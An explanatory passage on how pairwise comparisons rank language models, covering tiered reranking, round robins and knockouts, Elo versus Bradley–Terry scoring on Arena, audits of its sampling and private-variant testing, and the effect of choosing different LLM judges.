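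Agrawal and colleagues used the scores from the original word search as a rough measure of similarity. These scores varied about 40 percent less within a tier than among neighbouring documents that were not tied, which suggests that cycles tend to involve documents that are hard to separate. Larger groups produced more ties. On one set of queries, 100 documents formed an average of 93.7 tiers with groups of ten and 85.3 with groups of 20.

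Tiers do not remove order effects completely. BlitzRank provably never puts a document from a lower tier above one from a higher tier, but it may stop before it finds a cycle. In the three-document cycle, if it compares a with b and then b with c, it ranks a first without comparing c with a. If it instead compares b with c and then c with a, it ranks b first. Both answers are valid because all three documents belong to the same tier, but the user sees a ranking rather than a tie. Comparing larger groups makes this less likely, since any cycle within a group is visible at once.

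The guarantee also assumes that the judge makes no random errors. If ten documents form a perfect ranking and the judge wrongly prefers the last to the first, all ten collapse into a single tier. Agrawal and colleagues think such collapses are rare with capable models, but they leave an error-tolerant version to future work.

### Paying for less dependence on order

A round robin is practical when there are few options and the choice matters enough to justify comparing every pair. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes using one to choose translations for an international competition. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each wrote eight versions of every text. Gemini then compared each pair of versions in both orders, and each version's score was its wins minus its losses.

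Comparing all 16 versions this way would take 240 judgments per text. Wu and colleagues reduced this to 142 by running a separate round robin for each model's eight versions and comparing only the two winners with the other model's versions. This brings back a small agenda effect. Suppose one version beats all seven others from its own model but only two of the other model's eight, while another from the same model beats six of its seven and all eight of the other model's. The second version is eliminated in the first stage, even though it has 14 wins to the first's nine.

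In an earlier test with eight translations per text, the same judge's round-robin winner matched the human experts' top-rated translation 20 percent of the time for Chinese and 36 percent for Russian. A random choice would match it about 12.5 percent of the time. Comparing every pair removes the influence of the draw, but it can't correct the judge's disagreements with the experts.

Developers can also use extra comparisons to repeat each match in a knockout. If a judge is right 87.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, taking the best of three judgments raises the chance that the only correct answer wins an eight-answer bracket from 68 to 88 percent, with at most 21 comparisons. In practice, the errors are often not independent. Guan and Du found that asking one general question five times instead of once raised the chess score only from 59.33 to 61.67 percent, while using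 their five specialised judges, each with a different question, raised it to 70 percent.

The best format depends on the number of answers. With eight answers, running five differently seeded brackets takes 35 matches if the software doesn't reuse results, while a full round robin takes only 28. A developer who could run five brackets to check whether seeding matters could therefore run a round robin instead, where seeding has no effect. With 64 answers, five brackets take 315 matches and a round robin takes 2,016. One compromise is to reduce the 64 to eight in three knockout rounds and then compare every pair of those eight, which takes 56 + 28 = 84 matches. The draw can still eliminate a good answer early, but it no longer affects how the last eight are compared.

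## Leaderboards built from pairwise votes

Elo chess ratings depend on the order of the matches. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. If player a has rating R_a and player b has rating R_b, the formula gives a an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

and a win moves K × (1 − E) points from b to a. The constant K sets how quickly ratings change.

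Suppose models a and b start at 1,000 points each, with K = 32. Model a wins the first match and leads 1,016 to 984. The formula now gives b a 45 percent chance of winning, so when b wins the second match it gains 17.5 points instead of 16. It finishes at about 1,001.5, and a at 998.5. Each model has beaten the other once, but the later winner leads by about three points. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to both results at once gives a tie.

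The gap is much larger when wins come in runs. If a wins ten matches and b then wins ten, b finishes about 130 points ahead, which predicts that it will win 68 percent of future matches. If they alternate wins, starting with a, b finishes only about 14 points ahead. Counting recent results more heavily makes sense for chess players, who improve with practice, but a model with fixed weights does not change between matches.

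This became a practical problem for Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one before learning their names (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site first ranked models by Elo. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that replaying the site's matches in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, the organisers switched to Bradley–Terry scores, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports were much more stable.

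### Which models meet

The switch to Bradley–Terry scores removed the effect of match order. As with reward models, though, the scores can still depend on how often each pair meets if the votes don't fit the model.

In 2024 the organisers proposed choosing the pairs for which another vote would reduce uncertainty the most. If a pair has n votes and the estimated variance of a single vote is V, its chance of selection is proportional to

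√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

With equal variances, the rule makes a pair with 100 votes about eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that the site was using it.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, describes a different policy. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, but new and leading models can appear more often. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20 percent include no unreleased models. Arena reweights the votes when it computes scores, and states that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are.

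Reweighting can make a pair of models that were compared 100 times count as much as a pair compared 1,000 times, but it can't supply results for pairs that were never compared. The scores also still depend on which models are on the leaderboard. When all pairs count equally, Bradley–Terry scores rank models by average win rate, so a model that is unusually good at beating weak opponents benefits when more weak models are added.

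Voters can also have position bias. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10 percent of ordinary chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that votes in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit before counting the votes.

### Ranking against one fixed opponent

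Some automatic leaderboards use a much simpler schedule, comparing every model with the same baseline. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, and the leaderboard ranks models by their win rates.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of baseline model changes the ranking. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 190 pairs among 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions. It judged each pair of answers twice in each order, and they averaged its preferences. They then made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline. Only four models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings put 61 percent of the models in the same place.

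The overall win rates contained no cycles, so cycles among the models can't explain these changes. A small departure from the Bradley–Terry model is enough to cause them. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each beat the other 50 percent of the time, so they tie if either is the baseline. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72 percent of the time and GPT-4o won 68 percent, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher if Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

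Random error probably explains some of the changes too, because models are hard to tell apart when the baseline is much stronger or weaker than they are. Suppose two models have Bradley–Terry strengths of 50 and 40. Against a baseline of strength 45, they win 52.6 and 47.1 percent of the time, but against one of strength 1, they win 98.0 and 97.6 percent. Telling them apart with the second baseline takes about 12 times as many comparisons as with the first. Counting exact places also makes the rankings look less alike than they are, since a model that moves from last to first changes every other model's place.

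Results were less consistent when Xu and colleagues judged each pair of answers only once, with the answers in random order. The overall win rates then formed a cycle: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

They recommend a round robin with Bradley–Terry scores, and they compared its ranking with Arena's ranking from human votes. We can use their correlations to calculate how many of the 190 pairs the two rankings put in opposite orders. The second column uses a standard correction for the judge's preference for longer answers.

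| Schedule | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

Correcting for length brought 17 or 18 more pairs into agreement with human voters, compared with four or five for the round robin, so a developer who can make only one of these improvements would do better to correct for length.

The round robin also takes 190 match-ups to rank 20 models, instead of 19, and each match-up covers the whole set of instructions. To reduce the number of match-ups, Xu and colleagues designed a schedule called SWIM, based on Swiss tournaments. A new model first meets a random model from the list. After each match-up, the software updates the scores and pairs the new model with the closest-scoring model it has not yet met. Adding a model to a list of 100 takes seven match-ups instead of 100, and ranking 20 models from scratch takes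 65.

Without the length correction, SWIM matched Arena's ranking about as well as the round robin did, and better than the fixed baseline did. But the order in which models join and their random first opponents still determine which models are compared.

### Audits of Arena

Singh and colleagues examined about two million Arena battles involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They found that some models appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with 3.3 percent for a model from the start-up Reka.

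Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. It also objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8 percent of the data, because that figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure of 40.9 percent.

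Appearing in more comparisons makes a model's score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it. It can raise the score indirectly, because companies receive the prompts that users send to their models and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test made of Arena prompts. Arena pointed out that the test uses only 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so it can't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

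The audit's best-known finding is that companies could privately test several anonymous variants of a model and publish only the best one's score. In effect, this adds a preliminary round among a company's own variants, from which one advances. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google, mostly by asking the models who had made them.

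Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest score will usually be too high because it goes to the luckiest variant. Singh and colleagues give two estimates of this gain from their simulations, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena disputed these figures, saying they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

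A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about six points, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants will be overrated by an average of 2.2 standard errors, or about 14 points. The advantage is greater with fewer votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with margins of error of about 20 points. At that precision, the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would gain about 20 points by luck.

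Fresh votes gradually remove this advantage. If Arena pools all the votes equally, 3,000 new votes added to 3,000 old ones will halve the advantage. Since September 2025 Arena has labelled such scores "preliminary" until it has enough votes cast after the model's release.

More votes don't remove real differences between variants. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them, although their margins of error overlapped slightly. A company that tests 27 variants can pick the one that suits Arena's voters best, which gives it an advantage over a company that enters a single model. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, and that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows. The programmer Simon Willison objects that publishing only the winner rewards companies for gaming the system and hides useful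 information about the other variants.

Removing old models can also change the ranking, because the questions change over time. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. In one of their simulations, model B beats model D 90 percent of the time on one kind of task but only 20 percent on another. If both kinds are equally common, B wins 55 percent overall. If D retires while nearly all the questions are of the first kind, B's recorded win rate against D will be almost 90 percent. In the simulation, retiring D halfway through also changed the order of the remaining models. Arena now publishes a list of all retired models.

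### How few votes separate the leaders

When two models have nearly equal ratings, a few votes can decide which ranks first. Suppose each has 3,000 votes and wins about half of them. Deleting one win lowers a model's rating by about 0.12 points, so deleting nine of the leader's wins, or 0.3 percent of its votes, cancels a one-point lead. If the deleted wins are all over the runner-up, five are enough, because each deletion also raises the runner-up's rating.

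Routine changes to the data are less likely to have this effect. When Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently in January 2026, it reported only minimal changes in the rankings. That change was not meant to alter the leader, unlike the attacks in experiments cited by Singh and colleagues, in which attackers worked out which model had written an answer and voted for the one they wanted to promote. Since September 2025, Arena has excluded users with statistically unusual voting patterns, which makes such attacks harder. A lead of one or two points is still best treated as a tie.

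### Changing the judge instead of the schedule

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, kept the schedule fixed and changed only the judge. They took 4,000 Arena battles among nine models, each with a human vote, and had five LLM judges decide them again. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how many of the 36 model pairs each judge's ranking put in the opposite order from the human ranking.

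| Judge | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 4 |

Replacing the best judge with a middling one reversed another 11 percent of pairs, and replacing it with the worst reversed another 36 percent. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, moving from a fixed baseline to a round robin changed agreement on only 2 or 3 percent of pairs. The two studies used different models, and nine models allow only a coarse comparison, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the choice of judge usually matters more than the choice between a fixed baseline and a round robin.

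More comparisons may not help when the judge's preferences differ from people's. Human votes clearly favored one model in 23 pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to reproduce that result reliably in 16 of those pairs, even with the largest samples Han and Kim tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair. But agreeing with human voters does not prove that a judge is correct. The two smaller models at the top of the table may share more of the voters' preferences.

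*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect without matching models against opponents. Five models scored one another's answers, and their own, from 1 to 10. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first on its own scores but came last on the five-model panel's scores.

Their remedy is to schedule the judges. With five judgments per question, they measured how often each method put a different model first from the full panel's choice:

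| How judges are assigned | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges for one answer | 27% |
| Judges take turns | 20% |

Having the judges take turns gives each one equal weight, so differences in their generosity cancel out. It also leaves enough judgments to cover five answers per question instead of one. Biases that the judges share remain, as they do with a jury.

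Assigning judges unevenly can decide the winner. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example with two answers to a coding question: A is correct but terse, and B is polished but has a fatal bug. An expert judge prefers A 62 percent of the time, while two general judges each prefer it only 15 percent of the time. If all three judge equally often, A wins 31 percent of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong result look more certain. A would come out ahead if the expert made about three-quarters of the comparisons. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate each judge's own ranking alongside the consensus, so that users can see the disagreement.

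### Rankings designed for cycles

Some researchers rank models with voting rules instead of Bradley–Terry scores. One rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. In the earlier colour example, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts four of the pairwise preferences held by the five people, and any ranking with red first contradicts at least five. So this rule chooses blue, the Condorcet winner, while Bradley–Terry scores do not.

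Under this rule, a Condorcet winner comes first even if some pairs are sampled more than others, provided that it has a majority of the recorded votes against every rival. If a ranking places it lower, moving it to the top reverses only its order relative to the rivals that were above it. Each reversal reduces the number of contradicted votes, however many votes that pair has.

When there is a cycle, the result again depends on how often each pair is sampled. In the three-voter cycle, the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b contradict the same number of votes if every pair meets equally often. If a and c meet half as often as the other pairs, a-b-c contradicts the fewest votes, so a comes first, as it does with Bradley–Terry scores.

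Finding the exact best ranking becomes very slow with many models. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2025, instead learns a rating for each model using a smooth version of this kind of objective. The method still produces a single list, so it must break any cycle somewhere or give the models in the cycle equal ratings.

*Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) instead aims to return a set of leading models, either the top cycle or the smaller uncovered set. Both sets can change abruptly when one win rate crosses 50 percent, so it is hard to train a predictor to find them. The method therefore replaces each win or loss with a number between 0 and 1 that rises steeply as the win rate passes 50 percent. It treats a chain of wins as roughly as strong as its weakest link, and gives a model a high top-cycle score if strong chains lead from it to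 every other model. A similar calculation gives scores for the uncovered set. The user then sets a cut-off and reports every model that scores above it.

Alqithami tested the method on simulated comparisons and scored the results with F1, which is 1 if the reported set is exactly right and 0 if it shares no members with the true set. If both sets have six members and share four, F1 is 0.67. With 24 options and equal computing budgets, training on the uncovered set raised the average F1 from about 0.63 to 0.67 for sets that contained several but not all of the options. The method found exactly the right set only 1.16 percent of the time. On 36 datasets of real human preferences, a simple calculation from the vote counts did at least as well as the trained methods, but only three of these datasets had several leaders without including every option.

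The smoothing can also cause errors by itself. Suppose a beats b and c with 50.1 percent of the vote in each comparison, and b beats c with 90 percent. Then a is the Condorcet winner, but at the settings Alqithami examined, b gets a higher uncovered-set score because the method treats a's narrow wins almost as ties. If every pair is even, or there are no data, every option scores 0.625, so all of them would count as leaders under a cut-off of one half.

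Missing comparisons can make it impossible to determine the leading set from the votes. If a beats b, b beats c, and nobody has compared a with c, the leading set is either a alone or all three. Alqithami suggests reporting which models must belong to the set and which might. In this example, a must belong, while b and c might.

Finding the whole set reliably can take many votes, because one wrong result may change it. By Alqithami's bound, 465 votes per pair, or about 128,000 in total, are enough to get every pairwise winner among 24 models right with 95 percent confidence if each winner would receive at least 60 percent of the votes. If the closest winners would receive only 52 percent, a gap of about 14 rating points, the bound rises to about 3.2 million votes in total.
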